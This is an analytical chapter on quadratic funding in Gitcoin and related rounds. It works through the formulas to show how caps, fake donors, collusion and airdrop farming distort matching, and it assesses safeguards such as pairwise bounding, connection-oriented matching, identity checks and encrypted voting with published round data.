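According to Miller and colleagues, most Gitcoin rounds cap the share of the pool that one project can take and pass any excess to projects below the cap. The cap was 7% in a spring 2025 round described in *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* and 15% in one of the October 2025 rounds covered by *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*.

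Adding a third project, C, with ten donors of $1 like A's, and raising the pool to $240 shows how a cap changes incentives. Without a cap, A and C get $45 each and B gets $150. A cap of 50% cuts B to $120 and raises the other two to $60 each.

Another gift to B now attracts no subsidy, so B's donors free ride again, as they would with plain donations. One of them could cut her gift from $25 to $1 without reducing B's $120 subsidy. The cap also shifts losses from B to C when an eleventh person gives $1 to A. B loses nothing instead of $6, and C loses $6 instead of $1.80.

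B's backers can get around the cap by listing their work as two projects and giving $12.50 to each. Under the ordinary formula, the same donors gain nothing by splitting a project, as Buterin and colleagues point out. With the cap, each half gets $75, which restores the full $150. Organisers who use caps therefore have to check whether projects are really separate.

The order in which a funder caps matches and scales them to fit the pool also affects payouts. In December 2021, Gitcoin set a cap of 2.5% on a pool of $1 million, or $25,000 per project. Gitcoin's *Grants Round 12* (2022) explains that its software applied the cap first and then scaled all matches down to fit the pool, which cut the effective cap to about $7,000. About 130 projects hit that lower limit. Six days into the round, Gitcoin noticed the error and reversed the order. By its count, 41 projects gained and 525 lost, 137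 of them by at least $1,000. Only 22 reached the intended cap, and Gitcoin told them they might still want donations, because gifts to other projects could push them back below it.

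## Collusion and fake donors in quadratic funding

Under quadratic voting (QV), splitting votes among friends or false names lowers the cost of influence, but colluders gain only if the decision is worth something to them, because influence is all they get. Under quadratic funding (QF), someone who lists a project and can keep the money it receives can profit from the subsidy without caring about any public good.

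### One person posing as twenty donors

Buterin and colleagues consider a case where the weight α is 0.1, so the sponsor pays a tenth of the full subsidy. Someone lists a project and gives it x dollars from each of 20 accounts. He pays 20x, and by their calculation the project receives 0.1 × (20√x)² = 40x, so he doubles his money. With n accounts, he pays nx and receives αn²x, so he profits if he has more than 1/α accounts, which is ten here.

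This calculation leaves out part of their own rule. Under the mixture αS² + (1 − α)C, the project also keeps nine tenths of the direct donations, which adds 18x. He therefore receives 58x and makes a profit of 38x. In general, his profit is α(n − 1) times what he puts in, so two accounts are enough to make a profit. The break-even number of 1/α accounts applies only if the organiser keeps the donations and pays out only αS².

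An attacker who gives $1 from each fake account makes $1.90 per account, so he would give up if each fake account cost him more than that. But if he gives $100 from each, he makes $190 per account. The cost of fake accounts therefore deters him only if something also limits the size or number of his gifts.

### A cartel of a hundred

A group of real people can do the same thing. Buterin and colleagues also describe 100 people who each give $1,000 to a project and split the proceeds equally. They calculate that with α at 0.1, the payout is $1,000,000, or $10,000 each, for a net gain of $9,000 per person.

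But a member who secretly gives nothing reduces the payout only to $980,100. Her share falls by $199 and she saves $1,000, so she ends up $801 better off than if she had kept her promise. Every member has the same temptation, and Buterin and colleagues expect the cartel to die "the death of a thousand cuts". (Including the direct donations, a loyal member makes $9,900 and a cheat gains an extra $792.)

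This temptation exists only because α is low. If the others give $1,000 each, a member's best secret gift is α² times that amount, or $10 here. At α = 1, her best gift is the full $1,000, and giving nothing would cost her $990. The shared proceeds are a public good for the cartel, and full QF gives selfish people a reason to pay for public goods. Cartels therefore need no enforcement when the sponsor matches generously.

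Even when α is low, a cartel can survive if somebody checks what its members give. Suppose the project's owner keeps the proceeds and pays 100 recruits only after seeing their donations. After reimbursing them, he has $990,000 left, enough to pay each recruit up to $9,900. Recruits have no reason to cheat, because they are paid only if they donate. Public blockchains make this easy to check because anyone can see which account gave what. The recruits still have to trust the owner to pay them.

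Friends may be able to collude without bribing or checking on one another. Suppose $F of funding is worth 8 ln F dollars to each of ten people. If each considers only her own benefit, the project gets $80, which is the efficient amount. If each values the others' benefits as much as her own, they keep giving until another dollar of funding is worth only 10 cents to the whole group, and the project gets $800. Together, the friends are $112 better off than in the first case, but the sponsor pays $648 more.

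None of these friends has invented a donor or taken a bribe. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that quadratic funding is meant to foster communities but relies on donors not already having strong ties.

### Who loses when the pool is fixed

When the pool is fixed, any extra matching money comes from the other projects rather than the sponsor. In the earlier round with a pool of $195, project A had ten donors giving $1 each and project B had four giving $25 each. Suppose one of B's donors splits her $25 into $1 donations from 25 accounts. The square roots of B's donations then add up to 40 instead of 20.

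| | A's full subsidy | B's full subsidy | A's subsidy from the pool | B's subsidy from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest donations | $90 | $300 | $45.00 | $150.00 |
| One of B's donors uses 25 accounts | $90 | $1,500 | $11.04 | $183.96 |
| All of B's donors do | $90 | $9,900 | $1.76 | $193.24 |

The first attacker takes three quarters of A's subsidy without spending an extra cent. If B's money goes to her, she makes $34.

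A's donors could respond by splitting their own gifts. If everyone in both projects used 25 accounts, A would get $39 and B $156, close to the honest result. But if the platform matches only gifts of at least $1, A's donors can't split theirs, and the result would remain the one in the last row of the table.

Gitcoin's co-founder Kevin Owocki argues that fake identities turn QF into ordinary matching that favours the rich (Owocki 2026, in *Identity Infrastructure*). With a minimum gift, the result can be even worse. A's donors gave a tenth as much as B's, so ordinary matching would give A a tenth as much as B, but in the last row A gets less than a hundredth as much.

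### Backing each other's projects

Two people who each have a project in the same round can trade donations, which Pasquini calls reciprocal backing. Suppose each has $100 to give and the matching money is unlimited. If each gives everything to her own project, she gets her $100 back and gains nothing. If each gives $50 to her own project and $50 to the other's, each project receives (√50 + √50)², or $200, so each owner gains $100.

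This table shows one owner's net gain:

| | The other owner splits her $100 | The other owner backs only herself |
|---|---|---|
| She splits her $100 between the projects | $100 | −$50 |
| She gives it all to her own project | $191 | $0 |

The two owners are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by backing only her own project, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated.

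In a single round, the trade should therefore fail. But Gitcoin held a round every two or three months, and Pasquini shows that the trade can last if owners expect to meet again. Suppose they agree that any cheating ends the trade for good. An owner who cheats gains $191 once, while one who cooperates gains $100 every round. By these figures, cooperating is more profitable if the chance of another round is always at least 48%.

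Larger groups can survive some cheating. If n owners agree to spread their money evenly over all n projects, those who do so still profit as long as more than 1/√n of the group keeps the agreement. In a group of 25, that means more than five people. When the full subsidies add up to 20 times the pool, the threshold rises to about 60%, or 15 people. (Pasquini's printed formula has a sign error, but his 60% is right.)

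Pasquini's thresholds don't account for a project's ordinary donors, who make trading gifts more attractive. Suppose a project has 100 donors giving $1 each and receives a twentieth of its full subsidy. One more $1 gift then raises its total funding by about $11. Its owner could give $1 to each of ten other projects and still profit if only one of their owners gave $1 in return.

Pasquini also looked for such trades in Gitcoin's two rounds of late 2020, using the platform's lists of team members. About 20% of the gifts that project teams made to other projects were reciprocated. He considers this a lower bound because the lists may be incomplete.

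People who trade donations strategically should prefer partners in other categories, since those projects draw on separate pools. Of the three main categories, only community projects fit that prediction. Among them, 71% of reciprocal gifts crossed categories, compared with the 67% expected if category made no difference. Among applications, 56% did, compared with the same expected 67%. Some of the 20% may simply reflect people in a small field liking each other's work.

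### Paid donors and split projects

Other schemes are less well documented. *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022) reproduces an open offer to pay people for donating. It also reports that users flagged about 35 cases of suspected collusion in Gitcoin's eighth round, in December 2020. A single recruit can expose a whole scheme by reporting it, but nobody knows how many schemes went unreported.

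Project owners can also split one project into several. Gitcoin's *Defending Quadratic Funding In Grants Round 10 And Beyond* (2022) warns that this captures more of the pool, but splitting doesn't increase the total funding from the same donors unless it avoids a cap. If the donors divide between the new projects, the total falls. Under full QF, 100 donors giving $1 each bring a single project $10,000, but two projects with 50 donors each receive only $5,000 in total.

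Splitting can also make fraud harder to spot. Jiajia and colleagues describe how owners could spread a few dozen small gifts over several projects so that the donors' choices don't overlap, though nobody had reported such a scheme when they wrote.

Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* lists a larger case from round 15, held in September 2022, in which a "Sybil ring" of 33 projects had about $250,000 in matching money between them. It also notes that many of the projects removed from the round had been collecting matches from several pools at once, some up to the cap.

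### How many donors were fake

Gitcoin's most detailed published figures on fake donors cover rounds 11 to 15. Its fraud team looked for people using several accounts and stopped flagged accounts from influencing the match. The table combines figures from the round 15 report with estimates from Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*.

| Round | Share of donors flagged | Their share of donations | Their share of money donated | Estimated share of donors who were fake |
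|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, late 2021 | 5% | 7% | No figure | 6% |
| 12, December 2021 | 30% | 24% | 22% ($710,000) | 16% |
| 13, March 2022 | 12% | 8% | 5% ($68,000) | 14% |
| 14, June 2022 | 36% | 28% | 19% ($337,000) | 22% |
| 15, September 2022 | 23% | 33% | 17% ($225,000) | No figure |

Most flags came from software. In round 14, a machine-learning model produced 9,358 flags, simple rules produced 6,074 and human reviewers produced 641. Gitcoin's *Grants Round 12 Governance Brief* credits the model to the research firm BlockScience. The estimates in the last column are informed judgements by people who examined random samples of accounts. Nobody knew for certain who was behind each account.

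By those estimates, the system flagged too many accounts in rounds 12 and 14. In round 14, it flagged 16,073 accounts, but the reviewers' sample implied only about 9,900 fakes, with a margin of error of roughly 1,300. Even at the top of that range, more than 4,800 of the flagged accounts would have been genuine. Gitcoin blames this partly on cutting human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000.

The flagged share therefore exaggerates the trend. It nearly tripled between rounds 13 and 14, while the estimated share of fakes rose by a factor of 1.6. The size of the earlier jump is also uncertain. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimates that fakes were 2.6 times as common in round 12 as in round 11, with a range of 1.6 to 5.1.

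In round 15, flagged accounts made about 17 donations each, averaging $1.45, while other accounts made about ten, averaging $3.49. One would expect many small gifts from people splitting their money. However, the detectors look for suspicious donation patterns, so it isn't surprising that the flagged accounts show such a pattern.

The damage from fake donors is better measured by how much money moves between projects when the organiser removes them than by their share of all donors. If fakes made up the same fraction of every project's sum of square roots, removing them would leave the division of a fixed pool almost unchanged.

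In round 15, 68 projects gained more than $1,000 each from the removal and another 168 gained between $100 and $1,000. Only 59 projects lost more than $100. These counts imply that at least $85,000 moved between projects, and they fit Gitcoin's view that a few attackers were taking money from many projects. Gitcoin's own estimate of the "fraud tax" is higher, at $285,000 in round 15 and $879,000 in round 14, but it doesn't show how it calculated either sum.

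Gitcoin was studying its own rounds, and its fraud team had an interest in protecting its budget. The round 14 brief criticises the cut in human reviews and says that investigations of projects saved more than 11 times what they cost. According to *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a later history on Gitcoin's forum, round 14 relied heavily on closed-source analysis, which would have made the team's work hard for outsiders to check.

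### Donating for a later reward

Gitcoin attributed much of the increase in round 14 to *airdrop farming*. An airdrop is a gift of digital tokens from a blockchain project to its early users or supporters. According to ChainCatcher, Badger DAO and Stake DAO gave tokens to everyone who had donated in Gitcoin's eighth round. Mask Network rewarded only its own donors.

After that, a $1 donation to almost any project might bring a larger reward later, and someone with 50 accounts might collect 50 rewards. These donations affect how the matching pool is divided, even if the donor has no interest in it.

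Gitcoin's rules allowed people to farm airdrops, meaning to donate to projects in the hope of receiving tokens later, from one account but not from several. Even a farmer with one account misstates her preferences under QF, because she donates based on what she hopes to receive rather than what the project is worth to her. Identity checks can't catch her because she is a real person using her own name.

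A project can also openly promise its donors tokens, which amounts to bribing them with something that costs it little to create. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* reports that projects making such promises were more successful in rounds on both Gitcoin and another platform, DoraHacks.

Gitcoin's Citizens Round in June 2023 rewarded people who had helped the Gitcoin community. The organisers concluded that more than half of its 17,021 donors were airdrop farmers, because their accounts had routinely used services that might later give out tokens. Gitcoin also found evidence that many of these donors were bots, and it excluded some of them from the match. In a later account, Owocki said that the farmers "weren't breaking the rules" and did not mention the bots.

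The farmers did bring in real money. The round had a matching pool of $20,000 and attracted $82,968 in donations. If farmers gave as much on average as other donors, they donated more than $41,000, over twice the pool they were distorting.

Gitcoin later concluded that farming had skewed the match, noting that people whose work insiders considered extremely valuable had not placed near the top. But it also blamed donors' ignorance of who had done what, so farming may explain only part of these rankings.

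### Attacks on small and recent rounds

Small pools can attract attackers too. In July 2023, a pilot on the social network Lens let people tip posts and matched the tips from a $10,000 pool. It drew 581 tips, worth about $4,900 in total, from 181 accounts. *QuadraticLenster.xyz Launch Wrap-Up* mentions "some evidence" of a Sybil attack and an investigation in progress. Owocki wrote in 2026 that the attacks had begun almost immediately. Neither source gives the number of fake accounts or the amount they took.

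A round in Taipei that December is documented more precisely, because the attackers described it themselves. It had a pool of $3,000 and no identity checks. Six hours before it closed, the founder of one project and a fellow organiser decided to see how much they could take, as the latter recounts in *We became Sybils and attacked a quadratic funding event* (mashbean, 2023).

The platform passed each donation to the project immediately. The organiser gave $300, the founder sent it back to a second address, and the organiser donated it again. Using 12 addresses, they produced about $4,900 in apparent donations in a round with only about $200 in real ones. They calculated that the project would have received more than 90% of the pool.

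Reusing the same money makes fraud cheaper than Buterin and colleagues' example suggests. If the platform pays out immediately, someone posing as 20 donors who each give x dollars needs only x dollars, plus any transaction fees, because he can donate them 20 times.

The same Taiwanese community had held its own round a month earlier, also without identity checks. It had openly invited attacks to study them, but none came. The organisers thought the pool, about $1,400, might have been too small to be worth attacking.

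Fake donors had more to gain in two rounds that Gitcoin held with the donation platform Giveth in October 2025. *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports $300,000 in matching money for $36,657 in donations from 1,286 donors. Each donated dollar attracted about $8 in matching on average, compared with 24 cents in the Citizens Round.

These rounds used identity checks and a new matching formula designed to resist coordinated donations. The organisers also looked for fake donors who had passed the checks. According to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, excluding these donors would have made no practical difference to the payouts. Either few fake donors passed the checks, or the formula gave those who did almost no influence.

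## Changed formulas and safeguards

Under quadratic funding (QF), ten friends who want one another to benefit can attract as much extra subsidy as ten conspirators, and their donations look the same. A formula that pays conspirators less will therefore usually pay friends less too. Miller and colleagues describe a false identity as the extreme case of such a friend, one that donates only to benefit its creator.

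Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, conclude that blocking fake accounts alone can't make QF efficient. The proof of efficiency assumes isolated, selfish donors, so it fails even for "weakly coordinated normal human beings".

### Donors who care about one another

Let u_i(F) be person i's own benefit from F dollars of funding, and let α_ij be the weight she puts on person j's benefit, compared with a weight of 1 on her own. Francis Edgeworth introduced such "sympathy coefficients" in 1881. She donates as if her benefit were

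û_i(F) = u_i(F) + the sum of α_ij × u_j(F) over everyone else

Miller and colleagues prove that if even one person cares about another who benefits from the project, QF provides too much money. As in the original proof, each donor gives until û_i′(F) equals her share of the sum of square roots. Those shares add up to one, so

û₁′(F) + û₂′(F) + … = 1

The left-hand side contains each person's own benefit from another dollar, plus at least one positive term for sympathy. These individual benefits must therefore add up to less than 1, so the last dollar of funding brought less than a dollar of benefit.

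Even very mild sympathy can cause a large error in a big group. Suppose each of 100 people values F dollars of funding at 8 ln F dollars, so total welfare is highest when the project gets $800. If each person gives every other person's benefit 1% of the weight she gives her own, the project gets $1,592, and total welfare is $241 lower than at $800.

In the theorem, welfare includes only direct benefits, to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If it also included friends' goodwill, the equation above would be the condition for optimal funding, and $1,592 would be the right amount.

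The theorem also explains the earlier example, in which a project that benefits one person with nine friends draws money in a fixed pool away from a project that benefits two people. Suppose each beneficiary values a project at 8 ln F, where F is its funding, and the friends care about the one person's benefit as much as their own. With unlimited matching, the pair's project gets $16, which is the right amount. The one person's project gets $80 when it should get $8. If a fixed sum has to cover both projects, the pair's project should get two thirds of it, however many friends the other person has.

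### Limiting what each pair can attract

Vitalik Buterin proposed the first widely used fix in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. He was responding to a weakness in ordinary QF, which lets two people take nearly all of a fixed pool if they put enough money into a project they own.

The full subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors, in which each pair adds 2√(c_i × c_j). Buterin multiplies each pair's term by a coefficient

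k_ij = M / (M + T_ij)

T_ij, the sum of √(c_i × c_j) over all the projects in the round, measures how much the two donors' giving overlaps. M is an amount the organiser chooses. A pair that gives a lot to the same projects gets a low coefficient, on the assumption that the two already know how to coordinate.

Suppose three people give a project $1, $4 and $9, and nothing to any other project. If M is $6, the subsidy falls from $22 to $13:

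| Pair | Full subsidy | Coefficient | Subsidy after bounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $4 | $4 | 6/8 | $3 |
| $1 and $9 | $6 | 6/9 | $4 |
| $4 and $9 | $12 | 6/12 | $6 |

If all three give a hundred times as much, the full subsidy rises to $2,200, but the bounded one rises only to $35.30. No pair can attract more than 2M, so a group of n people can't attract more than n(n − 1)M, or $36 here.

The limit applies to both colluding people and false identities. In the earlier example, two project owners traded gifts of $50 and each gained $100. With M at $6, each gains $5.66.

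Under pairwise bounding, the limit on what one person can take still grows with the square of the number of accounts they control. Someone with 20 accounts can take up to $2,280, and a twenty-first raises the limit by $240. Pairwise bounding therefore also needs identity checks. Buterin suggests a lower M for accounts whose owners have given weaker proof that they are separate people.

Honest donors also lose matching funds, especially if they give generously. Ten strangers who each give $1 attract $77 instead of $90. If they each give $100, they attract $509 instead of $9,000.

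The weaker match brings back some free riding. If M is $6 and a hundred identical donors each end up giving $1, another dollar of funding would be worth $1.36 to them together. If they each end up giving $6, it would be worth $3.88. Under ordinary QF both figures would be $1, so the weaker match loses efficiency even when all the donors are selfish strangers.

One reader objected that people who care about the climate and support every climate project would lose their subsidy. Buterin replied that the calculation starts over each round, and that the rule treats ten $1 gifts to different projects the same as one $10 gift. He conceded that the rule discriminates against strong preferences, but argued that close-knit groups need less help because they have other ways to cooperate.

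The overlap also gives donors a new reason to misreport. If two people each give $6 to one project, it receives a $6 subsidy, but that subsidy falls to $4 if both also give $6 to a second project. A donor who mainly wants the first project to succeed may therefore give nothing to another project she likes.

Another reader pointed out that two conspirators can get around the rule by promoting separate fake projects to the public and never donating to the same one. Most of the money then comes from strangers, whose donations attract a high subsidy. Buterin agreed, and doubted that any funding rule could distinguish a project that benefits its supporters from one that has only convinced them it does.

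Gitcoin used pairwise bounding for the official results of its seventh round, but later moved to a rule based on groups instead of pairs of people.

### Discounting donors who share groups

Connection-oriented quadratic funding (CO-QF) rewards a project for support from people in different social groups. Platforms usually call it COCM, for "connection-oriented cluster matching". The organiser supplies a list of groups and a set of weights showing how strongly each donor belongs to each group. One donor's weights add up to 1. Miller and colleagues then calculate a project's subsidy in these steps:

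1. Take two groups, and find the project's donors who belong to the first but not the second. Multiply each one's gift by her weight in the first group, and add up the results.
2. Do the same for donors who belong to the second group but not the first.
3. Multiply the two totals together and take the square root.
4. Repeat this for every ordered pair of groups, so that each two groups count twice, and add up the results.

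If four people give $1 each and each is in a group alone, the subsidy is $12, as under ordinary QF. If they form two separate groups of two, it is $4. If all four are in a single group, it is zero.

The results depend heavily on the choice of groups. Gitcoin first looked for blockchain records of club membership and event attendance, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then tried grouping donors who had supported exactly the same projects. Attackers could defeat that scheme by adding small donations to a different project from each fake account, so that each account would be in its own group.

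Gitcoin eventually treated each project as a group. A donor belongs to the group of every project she supports, with a weight equal to the share of her donations that went to that project. Someone who gives $6 to one project and $4 to another has weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

With this choice, a person who supports only one project attracts no subsidy for it. The formula needs donors from both sides of a divide between two groups, and nobody outside project A's own group has given to A. The divide must therefore be between two *other* projects. Suppose Jana and Karl are A's only donors and give it $5 each:

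| Other gifts | A's subsidy under QF | A's subsidy under CO-QF |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $0 |
| Both give $5 to B | $10 | $0 |
| Jana gives $5 to B, Karl gives $5 to C | $10 | $5 |
| Jana gives $5 to B and $5 to C, Karl gives $5 to C | $10 | $0 |

In the last row, A loses its whole subsidy when Jana also gives to C, because no donor to A now supports B without also supporting C. If she understands the formula and cares most about A, she will not give to C even if she likes it.

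Joel Miller described a similar problem in the discussion below *How Much Does Plural QF Reduce Collusion Compared to Normal QF?*. An earlier plan grouped donors by the credentials they used to prove their identity. Having another credential could reduce the effect of a donor's gift, so people who could see the data might hide some of their credentials. Miller was changing the formula to remove that incentive.

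CO-QF makes fraud more expensive. Suppose somebody lists a worthless project and gives it $10 from each of 20 accounts. Under ordinary QF, the full subsidy is $3,800. Under CO-QF, it is zero unless the accounts are made to look different. If each account also gives $1 to a different honest project, at a total cost of $20, the full subsidy is about $345.

That is still profitable if the sponsor pays the full subsidy. But if the pool covers only 5% of it, he gets back $17 and loses $3, whereas under ordinary QF he would gain $190. With these gifts, he needs more than 23 accounts, and as many other projects, to make a profit. If he also owns some of those other projects, the side gifts come back to him, so the organiser still has to check which projects are real.

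Under ordinary QF, a donor who quadruples her gift at most doubles the project's subsidy, but a group whose members all quadruple their gifts quadruples it. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen wanted groups to face the same diminishing returns as individuals. By their definition, pairwise bounding isn't resistant to collusion, because new members keep adding pairs. Their first version of the connection-oriented rule is resistant, but the version now in use has weaker guarantees.

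The first version achieved its guarantee by taking a second square root of a gift whenever the donor had any connection to the other group. At Gitcoin, groups overlapped so much that the formula applied the second square root to nearly every gift, and all projects received similar amounts. Staff, organisers and project owners worried that good projects no longer stood out. The second version drops the extra square root and therefore loses the guarantee.

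### How much welfare it saves

When groups don't overlap, CO-QF treats each group as one donor. Selfish members of a group give too little because they free ride on one another, but sympathy within the group offsets this. Suppose 25 people are split into five groups of five and care only about members of their own group. If F dollars of funding is worth 8 ln F to each person, the right amount of funding is $200.

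| Weight on each fellow member's benefit | Funding under QF | Welfare lost | Funding under CO-QF | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $0 | $40 | $162 |
| 0.25 | $400 | $61 | $80 | $63 |
| 0.5 | $600 | $180 | $120 | $22 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $478 | $200 | $0 |

CO-QF is exactly right when members care about one another as much as themselves. For people with little sympathy, ordinary QF is better.

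Miller and colleagues simulated the same number of people and groups, with values that varied within and between groups. They ran 50 trials at each setting and measured the share of attainable welfare reached in equilibrium. They varied the total weight each person put on everyone else's benefit from 0.1 to 2. They also varied how that weight was divided, from equally among everyone else to entirely within the person's own group.

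They report that CO-QF did better than both QF and plain donations over the whole range, and that it didn't matter much whether the groups matched people's real sympathies. The result is plausible at high levels of sympathy but hard to reconcile with the published formula at the lowest level. If everyone's value equaled the average for her group, QF would achieve more than 99% of attainable welfare at a total weight of 0.1, and CO-QF about 54%. QF becomes optimal as sympathy disappears, so no other rule can beat it in that limit.

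The simulations also covered a single project with unlimited matching money, so they don't show how well CO-QF divides a fixed pool, which is what Gitcoin uses it for.

### What organisers thought of it

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers, all of whom considered CO-QF better than QF at distributing money. Five said it showed more clearly which projects would benefit the community, and three called it fairer. One organiser had told project owners not to try to game the system.

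One of them also described CO-QF's main drawback for honest donors. People who have watched the same projects deliver good work for several rounds may independently choose the same ones, and CO-QF penalises them for it.

Four of the eight worried that the new rule would discourage participation, since advertising was less effective and a gift no longer guaranteed a larger match. Two others saw this as an advantage because it gave donors a reason to look beyond a single project.

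These are the opinions of a few organisers and do not measure manipulation. Miller and colleagues avoided Gitcoin's employees, project owners and donors, who might have favoured the rule that helped them. One of the three researchers had worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the second version.

Miller and colleagues count 38 rounds on Gitcoin's platform after CO-QF became available in late 2023. Organisers used CO-QF, or a blend of it with QF, in 32 of them. Miller and colleagues give an adoption rate of 89%, but that matches the share of the money (about $4 million out of $4.5 million), while the share of rounds is 84%.

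### The same change in quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting (QV) with credits, an option's vote total is the square root of the amount quadratic funding (QF) would pay if the credits spent on it were contributions. Miller and colleagues propose using CO-QF instead of QF to calculate that amount before taking the square root.

This would undo the earlier trade between Rosa and Sam. They each put 50 credits on Rosa's favourite project and 50 on Sam's, which raised each project from 10 votes to 14.1. If the organiser puts Rosa and Sam in one group, their combined 100 credits on each project count as one person's, and each project gets 10 votes again.

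Honest groups would lose influence in the same way. If 25 people in one department each spend one credit on an option, they get five votes in total, while six people from six other departments who do the same get six. The rule gives less weight to agreement within a department, even if its members reached their opinions separately.

### Strategyproofness

None of these changes makes honesty the best choice regardless of what others do. Pairwise bounding approaches ordinary QF as M becomes very large, and CO-QF is identical to ordinary QF when every donor is a separate group. Gina, who gained by committing to a small gift before Hugo chose his, could do the same under either formula.

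Pairwise bounding removes even the special case in which QF is strategyproof. Suppose funding of F dollars is worth 6√F dollars to a donor. Under QF, her best contribution is $9 regardless of what others give. Under pairwise bounding with M = $6, her best contribution is $9 if she is the only donor, but only about $3.51 if another person gives $9.

The changed formulas and safeguards reduce the profit from coordinated donations or raise the number of accounts an attacker needs. They do this by making the effect of a gift depend on new information, such as which other projects a donor's fellow donors support, and this creates new reasons to misreport. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* says that six years of experiments with funding rules produced "no clear winners".

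### Checking who is donating

Identity checks address only false identities. Giveth (2025) required donors in the October 2025 rounds it ran for Gitcoin to pass a check by Human Passport, which looks for signs that an account belongs to a separate real person. They needed either a score above 50 from its statistical model or more than 15 points from credentials called stamps. Giveth also matched only gifts worth more than $1.

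*Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* discusses other ways to make extra accounts expensive. An organiser could require each account to lock up a deposit until the round ends. If the deposit were one ether (a digital currency), ten accounts would need ten ether. But an attacker could borrow the money and repay it when the deposits are returned, paying only interest. The rule would also exclude honest people who don't have the money for a deposit.

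Requiring people to log in with an account from another website, such as GitHub, is easier for them. But if the round runs on a public blockchain program, an attacker can skip the login by sending donations directly to the program.

The same post considers registration before voting the most reliable of these methods. The organiser closes the list of donors in advance, so nobody can add accounts once a close contest makes them valuable. This works only if someone checks the list, since a person who plans ahead can register several times. Early registration also reduces participation, because people have to sign up before they have seen any projects, and much of a round's support normally comes from donors whom the projects attract.

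A rising fee on popular projects would make large attacks less profitable. The post's example is a 40% fee once a project has received more than 20 ether. However, a project with many real supporters would pay the same fee.

### Audits and penalties

Audits can uncover collusion and false identities that leave a visible trace. Buterin and colleagues recommend examining small groups that make large gifts and receive large subsidies. They would fine cheats far more than the fraud was worth, to make up for undetected cases, and give the money to honest participants.

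The fines would have to be very large. In the earlier example with α at 0.1, someone with 20 accounts who gives $100 from each makes $3,800. If the organiser catches one such attack in ten and takes back the subsidy, it must also charge a fine of more than $34,200 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

Funding platforms can rarely collect such a sum from the anonymous owner of a blockchain account. Some check for suspicious patterns after a round and withhold the match if they find them. If the original donations still go to the attacker's project, he loses little beyond his fees and what he spent on the accounts, so he has little reason not to try.

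An audit that punishes unusual patterns can also harm innocent people. A small group of friends who make large gifts to a project they all use looks much like the groups that Buterin and colleagues want to examine.

### Donations that a briber can't verify

Encrypted voting addresses bribery, one form of collusion. The most common system is MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure). Donors encrypt their choices so that only the round's operator can read them. Donors can change their choices until the round closes. The operator then publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the count is correct without seeing individual choices.

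A recruit can show a briber one encrypted vote, but can't prove that she didn't replace it later. This secrecy also prevents projects from automatically sending digital tokens to everyone who supported them. Donors still have to trust the operator, who can read their choices and could sell that information.

Encryption also hinders one kind of manipulation by a single donor. If Gina can't prove to Hugo what she gave, she can't gain by committing to a small gift. She can still give less than the honest amount based on a guess about what Hugo will do.

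Encryption, like a secret ballot in QV, doesn't stop false identities or collusion among friends who trust one another. Gitcoin's *Analyzing MACI in Zuzalu’s Second Set of QF Rounds* also describes a cruder attack, in which a project owner pays people to film themselves donating in the last half hour. They could change their votes afterwards, but the owner would still profit if few of them did.

That analysis compares public rounds with later rounds that used MACI, for technology projects and events in the Zuzalu community. If bribery had fallen, donations should have become more varied. In the technology rounds, a measure of the daily variety of donations rose from 1.25 to 1.73, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. For events, it fell from 1.87 to 1.48 in one MACI round and to 1.79 in the other.

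Pairs of donors were about as similar in the encrypted technology round as in the public one, and more similar in one of the event rounds. This doesn't prove bribery, because people may have supported whichever event was nearest to them. In the encrypted rounds, people made far fewer accusations that projects were promising kickbacks, but this may be partly because they agreed more clearly on what behaviour was acceptable. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether MACI reduced collusion.

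The analysis also recalculated the payouts under the two changed formulas. Pairwise bounding would have moved 24.8% of the funding between projects, and CO-QF would have moved 57.8%. In the public rounds, the two rules agreed only 41.7% of the time on whether a project should get more or less, so removing "collusion" meant different things under each. In the encrypted rounds, they agreed 93.8% of the time. The higher agreement might mean that encryption removed bribery and left mainly groups of friends, but the rounds also differed in other ways.

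An organiser could in principle combine encryption with either formula. When Gitcoin published the comparison, it knew of no round that had done so and expected the combination to be technically difficult. Encryption would also make it harder for outsiders to check how the formula had grouped donors.

### How organisers run rounds in 2026

Gitcoin no longer relies on QF alone. It closed its own funding platform in May 2025 and split its next programme, which ran from that October into 2026, among six funding methods. Gitcoin assigned two QF rounds to Giveth, which used CO-QF. It also held a round for privacy projects, in which votes were encrypted. The organisers concluded that QF alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of software infrastructure.

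Payouts under CO-QF can depend little on the number of donors. In Giveth's larger round that October, one project reached the $10,000 cap with 604 donors and another reached it with about 29. Giveth treats a high match per donor as a sign of diverse support, but a few donors can also produce one by choosing their other donations to make their support look diverse.

The Ethereum security round in April and May 2026 combined most of the available safeguards. According to EtherWorld, a media partner of Giveth, the organisers accepted 134 of more than 250 applications. They checked donors with Human Passport, used CO-QF, and capped each project at 5% of the pool. They also looked for groups of fake accounts and for donors who got their money back and donated it again. They excluded these donations from the match but still passed them on to the projects, so the attackers didn't lose the money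 they had put in.

Experts with a badge for security work could donate without the usual identity check, and their donations carried four times the usual weight in the match. Of the 200 badge holders, 172 took part. The extra weight brings in knowledge that ordinary donors lack, but it also makes each expert a more valuable target for a briber, and the organisers didn't report using encrypted voting.

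Every accepted project received at least a third of an ether. These minimum payments totaled about 45 ether, or 7% of the pool, regardless of donations. They also gave people a reason to list one piece of work as two projects, so reviewing applications mattered more than it would have without a minimum.

Some organisers still use the original rule. The Tor Project says it will divide the pool for a campaign of ten projects "using the quadratic funding formula".

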